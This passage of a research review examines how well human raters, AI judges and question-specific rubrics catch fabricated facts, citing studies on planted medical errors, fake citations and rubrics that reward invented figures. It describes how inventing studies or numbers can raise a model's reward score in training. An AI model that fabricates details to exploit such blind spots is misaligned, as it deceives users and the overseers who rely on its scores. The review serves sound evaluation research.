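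An invented detail makes an answer less helpful, but raters can only mark it down if they recognise it, and an invented test looks like a real one. The high correlation between helpfulness and correctness scores does not show that raters recognise inventions, because the same people rated both qualities after reading the same answer. If 100 answers were identical except that each contained a different invention, raters might spot 30 of the inventions. They would give those 30 answers low marks for both helpfulness and correctness, and the other 70 high marks for both. The two scores would correlate perfectly even though the raters had missed 70% of the inventions.

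The correlation shows that people who believe an answer is wrong also tend to find it unhelpful. But even this is less clear than it seems, because the correctness scale's full name was "Correctness/Completeness". An answer that covered everything the user asked for could score higher on both helpfulness and correctness for that reason alone.

Wang and colleagues let raters choose "unsure" when they could not verify key information. They also discarded answers on which raters strongly disagreed about helpfulness. This makes the ratings more consistent, but it doesn't catch an invented detail, such as the Ashdown workshop, that all three raters believe.

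Even a judge that fully accepts the objection still has to detect the invention, as the drawer example shows. Suppose the judge gives the invented test no credit for coverage or examples when it notices the invention. The answer then scores 4, one point less than the honest one, but it still scores 10 if the judge doesn't notice. Inventing the test therefore raises the average score unless the judge catches at least five in six inventions. A judge that caught 30% of them would still give the inventing model 3.2 more points, on average, than the honest one.

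## Can human raters and AI judges tell that a fact is invented?

Human raters miss most factual errors in open-ended answers, especially when the answer sounds confident. AI judges catch more, but without a reference answer they rely only on what they learned in training, and an invented citation can still change their verdict. Measured detection rates are mostly well below the five in six at which inventing a test would stop being worthwhile in the drawer example. Most studies count factual errors of every kind, so the figures for fabricated facts alone are less certain.

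### What human raters miss

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected two sets of judgments on the same 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by language models. One group of online crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A second group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors much less.

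Raters might give factual errors little weight because they miss them or because they don't mind them. A second experiment suggests that they often miss them. The researchers had models write 1,500 more answers under hidden instructions, some asking for a cautious, uncertain tone and others for an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

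| Tone requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers contained errors twice as often as cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported errors in them less than a third as often. If the researchers' counts are right, the number of answers that crowdworkers reported as faulty was about 57% of the true number in the cautious group and only 9% in the assertive group. These are not exact detection rates, because crowdworkers may have flagged some answers that had no errors, and the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone. The first experiment also used the most common verdict among four raters, so an error that only one rater noticed did not count.

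Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could go in either direction, since better answers may sound more assertive.

The raters also had trouble judging facts separately from an answer's other qualities. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different question. Raters marked more factual errors in these answers, even though the mismatch didn't make the facts any less true and the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their more detailed ratings. If so, raters would also be more likely to miss an invented study in a polished answer.

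### A made-up name makes almost no difference

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions in twelve versions that varied in length, grammar and accuracy, including versions with deliberate errors. The minor errors were mainly made-up names and wrong numbers, so they closely resemble fabricated facts. For example, one answer about stress recommended meditation with a professional called John Zen. A version with major errors recommended Dr. Monty Farquhar's seminars and "Floga", which combines yoga with playing the flute.

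The researchers asked 377 crowdworkers, 20 annotators with master's degrees and two AI judges of the time to compare pairs of answers. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match. This table converts the gaps back into the share of comparisons that the correct answer should win against a flawed one of the same length (about 100 words), counting a tie as half a win.

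| Planted errors | Crowdworkers | Annotators with master's degrees | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| About three minor | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| About three major | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |

A single made-up name or number barely affected anyone's choice of answer, and even three absurd claims made crowdworkers only slightly less likely to choose an answer. The better-educated annotators and the AI judges did much better with absurd claims, but the facts a model invents are usually closer to the made-up name or number.

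Length also affected the ratings. Crowdworkers and both AI judges rated the long answers with several minor errors above correct answers of about 50 words. GPT-4 sometimes preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one even when its explanation identified the errors. As in the drawer example, it noticed the errors but gave more weight to something else.

### Would a link to the source help?

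A reader could in principle check a claim that comes with a link. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024), 96 crowdworkers rated answers to ten search questions. Each question had four handwritten answers, which were either true or false and came either with or without a link. For a question from someone who liked hiking and Malbec wine, the false answer recommended the Penedès region of Spain, which does not produce Malbec, and linked to a real website about wine tours there. Workers could open the links, and the researchers chose errors they considered easy to detect.

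The paper concludes that users could not recognise the factual errors. The truth of an answer did have a statistically significant effect on how correct workers thought it was (p = 0.014), but the effect was too small for the researchers to classify even as "small". Neither truth nor the link had a significant effect on workers' satisfaction or on their confidence in the answer.

Workers were nevertheless more satisfied with answers they believed to be correct (correlation 0.63). They seem to have valued accuracy but been unable to recognise it. This adds to the doubt about the high correlation between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2.

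In a companion experiment, 27 other workers rated answers to questions with several sides, such as how Watergate affected Richard Nixon's legacy. The group was small, but the workers did notice when answers covered only one side. If raters notice missing information but not invented facts, a model can raise its score during training by making up facts to fill the gaps.

### What the raters had to do, and how long it took

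Poor instructions don't explain all of this. Hosking and colleagues told the people marking errors to check the facts on Wikipedia or Google. They didn't tell the group giving overall scores to do so, and instead asked them to use whatever criteria seemed important and to imagine how happy a user would be with the answer.

The first group's pay indicates how much checking its raters could have done. They received £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read the question and both answers, look for at least seven kinds of error in each answer, and give an overall score. The second group received half as much per pair, which implies less than a minute and a half.

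Other studies allowed similar amounts of time. Wu and Aji made crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, and their better-educated annotators spent about two minutes on each pair. Łajewska and colleagues paid $3 for ten answers, based on the US minimum wage, which works out to about two and a half minutes per answer, including a written comment. Looking up one invented study could easily take longer.

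Asking raters about errors changes how they score. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the raters who had just checked for errors, and these scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error than the other group's scores were. The checklist presumably made raters give more weight to the errors they found, but errors they missed could not lower their scores.

More time and expertise help, but graders still disagree. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote business and finance questions and graded models' answers to them. They had reference answers and could consult any outside resource except chatbots. Across these answers and others to mathematics and reasoning questions, all three graders agreed on only 54%. The researchers excluded 14% because the graders reached no consensus or the consensus was "not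 sure".

### AI judges depend on what they already know

An AI judge with no reference answer or access to documents has only the question, the answer and whatever it learned in training. If it learned that refrigeration makes bread go stale faster, it can confirm that part of the bread answer. It is less able to check the study by Halvorsen and Pruitt. It doesn't recognize the study, but it also wouldn't recognize thousands of real studies about food, so this is only weak evidence that the study was invented.

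Krumdick and colleagues tested how much an AI judge's performance depends on its own knowledge. They had each judge answer the questions, and human experts graded its answers. Then they measured how well the judge's verdicts on other answers matched the experts', separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and questions it had not. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what would be expected by chance.

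| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, expert reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it could not answer than on questions it could. Phi-4's agreement on the questions it could not answer was close to chance. An expert reference restored most of the agreement, which suggests that the main problem was missing knowledge, though hard questions may also be harder to grade.

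A model is most likely to invent a detail when it doesn't know the real one. An AI judge with similar training probably won't know it either, so it may miss the invention. The judges in this study also passed more wrong answers when grading their own work than other models' work.

AI judges tend to be generous when they can't tell whether an answer is correct. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that, without reference answers, they often gave credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed 85% of their verdicts in the most extreme case, though the typical share was lower. A comparison with some human ratings showed that the changes were generally improvements.

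In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges working without references rated answers to 5,000 prompts, and their ratings bunched near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to most answers looking strong in isolation.

### Invented citations sway judges more than confident wording

The judges' instructions may encourage a preference for detail. Wu and Aji's prompt asked their AI judges about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, so a judge that gave credit for an invented name was partly following the prompt. A citation adds detail and also looks like evidence that the claim is true.

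Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested how citations affect an AI judge's choices on 500 questions about common misconceptions. For each question, the judge chose between a correct answer and an incorrect one. A language model had added fake citations and scholarly language to the incorrect answer and made the correct answer sound casual or unsure. In one pair, the correct answer was that nothing in particular happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The incorrect answer was that the phone dies, with a fake citation to a 2021 paper by Sokolov and others.

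A second set of questions used assertive wording instead of citations. The incorrect answer might begin "It is an indisputable fact that", while the correct one was tentative. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the correct answer, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Judge | Assertive wording | Fake citations | Fake citations, with a warning | Fake citations, after self-review |
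|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Assertive wording, which made crowdworkers overlook many errors in 2023, hardly affected Claude Opus 4.6. Fake citations made it choose the wrong answer about a fifth of the time, and with them the much smaller Gemma model did no better than guessing. Both sets of questions came from TruthfulQA, so the judges probably knew most of the answers and chose wrongly because of the citations. The researchers did not report how the judges did on the same pairs without citations, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

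### Warnings, self-review and separate scores

The simplest remedy, telling the judge to put facts first, does not fully solve the problem. Yin and colleagues told the judge in their standard prompt that its "primary objective is to focus on factual correctness" and that it should avoid bias, but Claude Opus 4.6 still chose 106 of the 500 answers with fake citations.

A specific warning worked better, correcting 62 of the 106 mistakes. The researchers told the judge that citations and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct, and that it shouldn't penalise an answer for lacking citations or sounding unsure. However, every citation in the test was fake and belonged to a wrong answer, so a judge that always rejected the answer with a citation would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether the warning made judges better at recognising fake citations or merely more suspicious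 of all citations, which would lead them to mark down answers with real ones too.

In self-review, which the paper calls self-debiasing, the judge chooses an answer, checks its choice for signs of bias, and then chooses again. This method corrected only 28 of the 106 mistakes. The judge typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still labelled its choice unbiased because the false answer was relevant to the question.

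One question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The correct answer said, a little doubtfully, that there is no link between autism and the MMR vaccine. The incorrect answer said that Wakefield had documented one. The judge wrote in its review that the paper was fraudulent, but kept the incorrect answer because it answered the question more directly. The paper is real, though since retracted, so the judge's mistake was not a failure to spot an invented source. Asking the judge to look for "any systematic bias", without naming the kind, helped even less, raising accuracy on the fake citations from 78.8% to 80.8%.

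Another remedy is to score accuracy separately. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 compare the same answers on accuracy, helpfulness and language in separate requests.

| Answer | GPT-4's overall rating | Accuracy rating | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1482 | 1200 | 1384 |
| One minor error, about 100 words | 1415 | 1120 | 1378 |
| About three minor errors, about 100 words | 1206 | 993 | 1248 |
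| Correct, about 50 words | 1096 | 1158 | 1009 |

When GPT-4 rated accuracy separately, it ranked the short correct answer above the long one with several errors, reversing its overall ranking. When it rated helpfulness, it still strongly preferred the long answer, and a single made-up detail lowered an answer's score by only six points, a negligible amount. Scoring accuracy separately therefore made use of knowledge that GPT-4 already had but had not given enough weight. It did not help the crowdworkers, who gave short answers almost the same accuracy rating whether they were correct (963) or had several major errors (955).

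Adding more AI judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) combined three language models into a panel and found that its median verdict never beat the best single judge in the comparison, though that judge had a slight advantage because the researchers picked it after seeing the results. On 92 mistakes that another judge had made in applying rubrics to medical answers, the three models repeated its verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. If three judges all accept an invented study because none of them knows the field, a majority vote will accept it too.

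### Reference answers help most when there is one right answer

In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, the judge improved most when it was given an expert-written answer. With this reference, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without one. On the questions GPT-4o could not answer, the reference raised its agreement with the experts from 0.16 to 0.81.

The reference has to be correct. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references for those questions, its agreement fell slightly, to 0.13. References with deliberate mistakes made judges reject many correct answers. Some widely used references do contain errors. The researchers checked 40 that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, and found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15. GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as the experts' references once people had confirmed that they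 were correct. But checking takes time, and so does writing from scratch, which took about an hour for each finance question and its reference.

An AI judge may also ignore a correct reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges overruled some deliberately wrong references and so reached the right verdict. But a judge that has learned something false cannot tell a wrong reference from a correct one that contradicts what it learned. In experiments that replaced the right name in a reference with a wrong one and changed the candidate answers to match, many judges graded by what they had learned in training, although their task was to follow the reference. Common prompt changes did not solve the problem. References are therefore least reliable for correcting a judge's confident errors, where they are most needed.

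A reference answer helps the judge less when the question is open-ended. The finance questions had definite answers, so a correct reference gave the judge most of what it needed. A reference for the bread question would omit the invented Halvorsen and Pruitt study, but it would also omit many true details that a good answer might include. If the judge treats everything missing from the reference as false, it will penalize those true details, but if it ignores whatever is missing, it will miss the invented study.

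*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found signs of this problem with news summaries, which can be correct in many different ways. On its own, a correct reference summary didn't help the judge. Giving the judge the original article improved its precision, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that improvement, and the judge flagged many more errors that weren't real. It may have been objecting to true details that the reference left out, though the experiment doesn't establish this. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

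### How much have stronger judges helped?

Judges have improved unevenly since 2023. Assertive wording almost never misled Claude Opus 4.6 on the common misconceptions in Yin and colleagues' test, and with a warning the model also resisted most of the fake citations. Newer, stronger models may do better. But the errors in this test are relatively easy to catch because they contradict things a well-read judge knows, while an invented study of bread or drawer wax may not contradict anything.

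Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a benchmark that asked whether a source document supported each claim, and found that access to the document affected accuracy far more than which judge was used. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. All three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

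These scores can replace the invented detection rates in the drawer example. The judge's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, q − f, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For the best judge without the document, q − f is about 0.17, so accuracy would need a weight of almost 29, about three-quarters of the rubric, before inventing the wax test stopped raising the expected score. For the best judge with the document, q − f is 0.59, and a weight of about 8.5, roughly half the rubric, would be enough.

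The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges without the document, because a claim can be true even if that document doesn't support it. A claim that cites a nonexistent study is both false and unsupported by any document. But the drawer question comes with no document, so the judge would first have to search for one.

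## Do question-specific rubrics catch fabricated facts?

A question-specific criterion specifies which fact an AI judge should look for, so it can make up for some gaps in the judge's knowledge. In two sets of medical experiments, Farrow and colleagues found that such criteria help a judge choose between a true answer and a false one. These criteria help much less when an otherwise good answer contains one invented detail, because the rubric seldom has a criterion about that detail.

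### Choosing between a true answer and a false one

The first experiment used pairs of answers, one true and one false, from the test set in *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Each question comes from the title of a medical research paper, and the true answer is the conclusion of the paper's abstract. A language model wrote the false answer to resemble the true one. A pair counts as easy, medium or hard depending on how many of three strong models failed to spot the false answer.

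Farrow and colleagues started with 1,000 pairs and dropped 510 in which the true answer made sense only alongside the paper, for example because it mentioned "our findings". False answers rarely referred to a study in this way, so the judges could have used the difference as a clue. In the remaining 490 pairs, three judges scored each answer separately against three rubrics:

- The generic rubric was the researchers' own list of twelve criteria, which they applied to every question.
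- OpenRubrics, the rubric-writing model with instructions to write universal principles, produced about 8 criteria per question.
- The software behind RubricHub produced about 29 criteria per question, most of them naming specific facts. The researchers gave it the rest of the abstract from which the true answer came.

They compared the rubrics using *paired AUROC*. AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is a common measure of how well scores separate two groups, but the paired version needs no curve. Each pair counts as 1 if the true answer scores higher, 0.5 if the answers tie and 0 if the false answer scores higher, and the paired AUROC is the average over all pairs. For example, if the true answer wins six pairs out of ten, ties three and loses one, the paired AUROC is 0.75.

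A value of 1 means the true answer always scores higher, and 0.5 means the scores favour neither answer. A judge can get 0.5 by picking at random or by always giving both answers the same score. The measure ignores the size of the gap, so a false answer that loses by one point counts the same as one that loses by fifty.

| Judge | Generic, all pairs | Generic, hard pairs | OpenRubrics, all | OpenRubrics, hard | RubricHub, all | RubricHub, hard |
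|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 | 0.397 | 0.626 | 0.513 | 0.785 | 0.736 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.649 | 0.500 | 0.658 | 0.582 | 0.817 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.641 | 0.669 | 0.580 | 0.826 | 0.792 |

With the generic rubric, results varied widely between judges. Qwen3-14B, the smallest, did worse than chance on the hard pairs, scoring the false answer higher in 47% of them and the true answer higher in 26%. With the RubricHub criteria, the judges performed almost equally well, and Qwen3-14B did about as well overall as GPT-4.1 did with the generic rubric.

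More specific rubrics did not always do better, though. GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics than with the generic list, which includes three criteria on factual accuracy. It also did worse with RubricHub than with the generic list on easy pairs (0.907 against 0.933) and medium ones (0.798 against 0.863). GPT-4.1 could probably judge the easy and medium pairs without specific criteria, so those criteria improved its results only on the hard pairs.

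The test was also unusually favourable to RubricHub, since its software had been given most of the abstract. Farrow and colleagues gave the same text to a small language model trained to check whether one passage supports another. On the hard pairs, this model separated true answers from false ones almost as well as the RubricHub rubrics did. Most of the rubrics' advantage therefore seems to have come from access to the right document, which a rubric writer often won't have.

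### Which criteria separated true from false

Under the generic rubric, most of the score gap between true and false answers came from the criteria on factual accuracy and following medical guidelines. Scores for relevance and completeness barely differed. On hard pairs, the false answers tended to score higher on such general qualities, which the researchers attribute to those answers being confidently wrong.

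The RubricHub rubrics showed a similar pattern. Farrow and colleagues used a language model to sort the 5,633 criteria for the hard pairs into fact-checking criteria, which can be checked against a textbook, and criteria that need judgement, such as whether an answer is well organised. About 79% were fact-checking criteria. Among the criteria that at least one of the two answers met, fact-checking criteria were about twice as likely as the others to distinguish between the answers.

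The researchers then removed the fact-checking criteria and recalculated GPT-4.1's scores. Its paired AUROC on the hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662. The true answer won 47% of the pairs, down from 77%, and the false answer won 14%, down from 19%. Ties rose from 3.6% to 39%, so the rubric failed to separate the two answers far more often.

Part of this drop may be due to the shorter rubric. Removing four-fifths of any rubric leaves fewer ways for two scores to differ, and the researchers don't report the effect of removing the same number of criteria at random. This problem doesn't affect the finding that fact-checking criteria were individually more useful.

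### One planted error per answer

An invented study or dose may be the only fault in a long and otherwise good answer. The second experiment tested this case, which is harder than *MedHallu*, where the two answers in a pair differ throughout. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three medical benchmarks that come with rubrics: HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, which has questions from practising clinicians, and LiveMedBench, which has cases from online medical forums and similar sources. Another model inserted one error into a copy of each answer and left the rest almost unchanged.

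The errors covered all thirteen types in the researchers' classification. These include fabricated evidence, wrong doses, recommending a drug the patient must not take (a missed contraindication), giving the wrong cut-off for action (a threshold error), adding an unsupported second diagnosis, and telling someone who needs urgent care to wait (under-triage). Before each edit, two models had to agree that the answer could contain that type of error. Afterwards, software checked how much of the text had changed, and another model checked that the error was present, could affect diagnosis or management, and fit smoothly into the prose.

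The model that planted the errors had no access to the rubrics. According to Farrow and colleagues, an earlier test by Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, instead used a model to introduce errors that contradicted the rubric. That earlier design shows whether a judge notices a violation of a criterion already in the rubric. Planting errors without access to the rubric also shows whether the rubric has a suitable criterion.

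Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In one answer about a child's ear infection, the planting model had replaced paracetamol and ibuprofen with aspirin, which can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition, in children. Reviewers thought the error could matter in every review of a wrong dose, wrong threshold or under-triage, but in only half the reviews of fabricated evidence.

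Each benchmark's usual judge then scored the original and the altered answers separately.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

A tie was the most common result on all three. It nearly always means the judge reached the same verdict on every criterion for both answers, so the error did not affect the score.

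Even the 31.1% for HealthBench overstates how often the rubric caught the error. When GPT-4.1 graded the same HealthBench answers again on another day, 13% of the pairs changed outcome, so some of the differences are noise. Noise should favour the altered answer about as often as the original, so we can better estimate real detection by subtracting the share of pairs where the altered answer scored higher from the share where the original did. This gives about 20% on HealthBench, 9% on LiveMedBench and 3% on HealthBench Professional.

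### Why a hundredfold dose can leave the score unchanged

Farrow and colleagues open their paper with two answers to the same question, one with a safe instruction and the other with a dose a hundred times too high. A judge using the same rubric for both gives them indistinguishable scores.

Suppose the rubric for a question about a headache requires the answer to recommend a suitable painkiller, warn against combining it with certain other medicines, and explain when to see a doctor. An answer could meet all three criteria and still recommend a hundred times the correct dose. To catch the error, the rubric would need a criterion that states the correct dose.

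The rubric's author doesn't know which numbers an answer will contain. An answer may mention several drugs, each with its own dose, interval and length of course. In one worked example for the planting model, the daily dose of a steroid for an asthma flare drops from 40 mg to 5 mg. In another, a course of blood thinners shrinks from three months to three weeks. To catch any such change, the rubric would need a separate criterion for every number, including numbers for drugs that its author never thought of.

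Some errors are easier to anticipate. A doctor writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can see that the case may be urgent and add a criterion that the answer should send the patient to hospital. An altered answer that advises waiting would fail that criterion. The researchers had three language models identify which question-specific HealthBench criteria concerned each planted error. The last column of this table shows how often they found none.

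| Planted error (HealthBench) | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | No criterion about the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 47% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 72% |
| Additional diagnosis | 19.0% | 66.8% | 14.2% | 80% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 88% |
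| Fabricated evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 95% |

Under the rubric, the original answer won most pairs for only the first three types. For the last four, the researchers could not distinguish its win rate from chance. The reviewers agreed unanimously that the errors in doses and thresholds could change a patient's care, so harmlessness cannot explain the result for those errors.

When a rubric had a criterion relevant to the altered fact, it helped only a little. Criteria about the altered dose had a paired AUROC of 0.616, compared with 0.511 for generic criteria. For thresholds, the figures were 0.638 and 0.501. One likely reason for the small gain is that the researchers counted a criterion as relevant to a wrong dose if it mentioned the drug, so some of these criteria may not have stated the correct amount.

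Rubrics miss fabricated evidence and additional diagnoses for a different reason. The planting model added them to the answer and left almost all the original text in place, so the altered answer should still meet any presence-based criterion that the original met. Only an absence-based criterion could lower the score, and a general one against unsupported claims would again require the judge to recognise the invented study without help from the rubric.

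An invented study can also earn points, as the wax test did in the drawer example. Altered answers with fabricated evidence scored higher than the originals in 15.6% of pairs, the highest share for any error type with more than six pairs. Much of this could be noise. But adding an invented study lowered the score only about three percentage points more often than it raised it.

### Would more criteria or a better judge help?

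HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench, which probably explains many of its ties. But longer rubrics were not consistently better at catching errors. Farrow and colleagues divided the HealthBench questions into five groups by rubric length. Paired AUROC was 0.573 for the shortest rubrics, rose to 0.638 for those with about 10 to 13 criteria, and fell to 0.597 for the longest.

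Longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but not because they caught more errors. When the two scores differed, the original answer scored higher 88% of the time with the shortest rubrics and only 68% with the longest. Each extra criterion adds another chance for the judge's verdict to vary at random. Only 8% of the question-specific criteria had anything to do with the error, and the rest performed close to chance.

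A stronger judge helped with some errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 regraded 2,039 HealthBench pairs with errors planted by a different model. Overall paired AUROC was 0.608 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GLM 5.2 and 0.656 for Gemini. Gemini was far better than GPT-4.1 at marking down an additional diagnosis (0.780 against 0.512) and somewhat better with fabricated evidence (0.611 against 0.540), but no better with wrong thresholds (0.539 against 0.549). Ties were still the most common result for all three judges, though only narrowly for GLM 5.2. Stronger models released since then may recognise more errors that no criterion covers.

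However, errors seem harder to detect in better answers. Errors in answers by OpenBioLLM-70B, a weak medical model, were easier to detect (0.664) than errors in o3's answers (0.608). OpenBioLLM-70B's answers were also less than half as long as o3's. Judges caught errors less often in longer answers, but length explained less than half of the difference between models, and the researchers don't know what explains the rest.

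Farrow and colleagues also tried adding a criterion for each error type and searching the web for evidence on each claim. Both methods caught some errors that the benchmarks' own rubrics had missed.

### Planted errors and unverified originals

The errors in this experiment were artificial. When a model invents a study on its own, the answer may also be weak in other ways, so it might score low on the rubric even if no one noticed the invented study. Natural errors may also be more or less conspicuous than the planted ones, which had to pass a check for fluency. However, planting a single error keeps everything else the same, so a difference in scores beyond the usual noise must come from that error.

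Nobody verified that o3's original answers were correct. If an original already gave a wrong dose and the planting model replaced it with another wrong dose, a tie would be the right result. Similarly, if an original already failed a criterion, a planted error can't lower its score on that criterion. Either problem would make rubrics look worse than they are, but they can't easily explain why rubrics caught under-triage so much more often than wrong doses in answers by the same model.

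The researchers used only 500 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations because of the cost. All three benchmarks are medical, so the exact rates may differ in areas like law or home repairs. Rubrics probably miss added details in those areas too, since the problem comes from how rubrics work.

### Negated sentences and irrelevant ones

*RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, 2026), a broader test, also found that scores respond more to some kinds of damage than to others. It altered answers from HealthBench and WildBench by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences at random, or adding irrelevant ones. Scores fell sharply as the share of reversed sentences grew, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect. Lowering the score by even 25% often required changes to more than 35% of the sentences.

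This fits the results for planted errors. If a criterion requires the answer to recommend seeing a doctor, reversing that recommendation makes the answer fail, but adding an unrelated sentence does not. A fabricated study is more like an added sentence than a reversed one, and because it is on topic, a judge has even less reason to object to it.

The good results for reversed sentences are therefore weak evidence that rubrics catch fabricated facts. A developer could reverse a few sentences, see the score fall, and conclude that the rubric detects falsehoods, even though an answer with an invented source would still get full marks under the same rubric.

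### When the rubric asks for an unsupported fact

In the experiments so far, rubrics usually missed an error because they had no criterion about it. Language models now write many rubrics, and they sometimes include a criterion that requires a claim the evidence can't support. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ImpossibleRubrics* with questions that press for a firm conclusion and come with a fixed set of documents that don't justify one. To answer honestly, a model has to explain why it can't give the conclusion.

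One question asked for a single definitive probability, to one decimal place, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents came from a 2022 review that found no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about patients already in hospital. The documents didn't give this probability, and the lack of trials doesn't mean it is zero.

A Claude Sonnet model nevertheless wrote a rubric that treated the probability of prevention as zero. Of the 100 points, 15 were for giving a single percentage, 15 for expressing no uncertainty, and 20 for stating that the probability was 0.0%, which a note in the rubric calls "the only defensible packet-faithful answer". A reply that gave 0.0% scored 100, while the honest reply, which explained that the documents provide no basis for a probability, scored 36.

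This criterion is entirely specific to the question, and a judge could apply it perfectly without penalizing an invented figure. A generic criterion against unsupported claims would at least have given the judge a reason to mark the figure down. A model trained on this rubric would score higher by inventing a figure than by saying that none exists.

Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 such questions. A rubric failed if a reply that went beyond the evidence scored at least as many points as the honest one. Claude Opus 5's rubrics failed least often, on 8% of the questions, and GPT-5.4-mini's failed most often, on 26%. These figures don't measure how often models actually write unsupported replies.

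The failures were concentrated in a few kinds of question. Rubrics by three Claude models failed on 52% to 60% of the questions the researchers classed as having insufficient evidence, and on 16% to 24% of "objective conflict" questions, the type that includes the ivermectin question. They never failed when the documents directly contradicted an assumption in the question. Rubric-writing models apparently detect false assumptions more easily than gaps in the evidence.

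The failure rate also depends on which model decides whether a reply has gone beyond the evidence. In a separate check on 45 of the harder questions, the researchers changed only that model and kept the rubrics, replies and scores the same. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two models flagged every reply that Opus 5 flagged, but all three used the same written rules, which may contain mistakes. Opus 5 also made the decisions behind the 8% to 26% range, so those figures may be too low, unless the other two models were too strict.

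## What happens when models are trained on these scores?

When a rubric misses an invented study, one answer scores a few points too high. In training, this mistake matters more because it also affects how the model learns to answer. In 2026 experiments, small open models trained on rubric scores wrote longer, more complete answers with more false claims.

A rubric score can rise for two reasons even when the answers don't improve. The judge may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed an experiment that separates these two causes.

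### One small model, two judges and a panel

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub. The model wrote 16 answers to each question without seeing the rubric, and an AI judge scored them.

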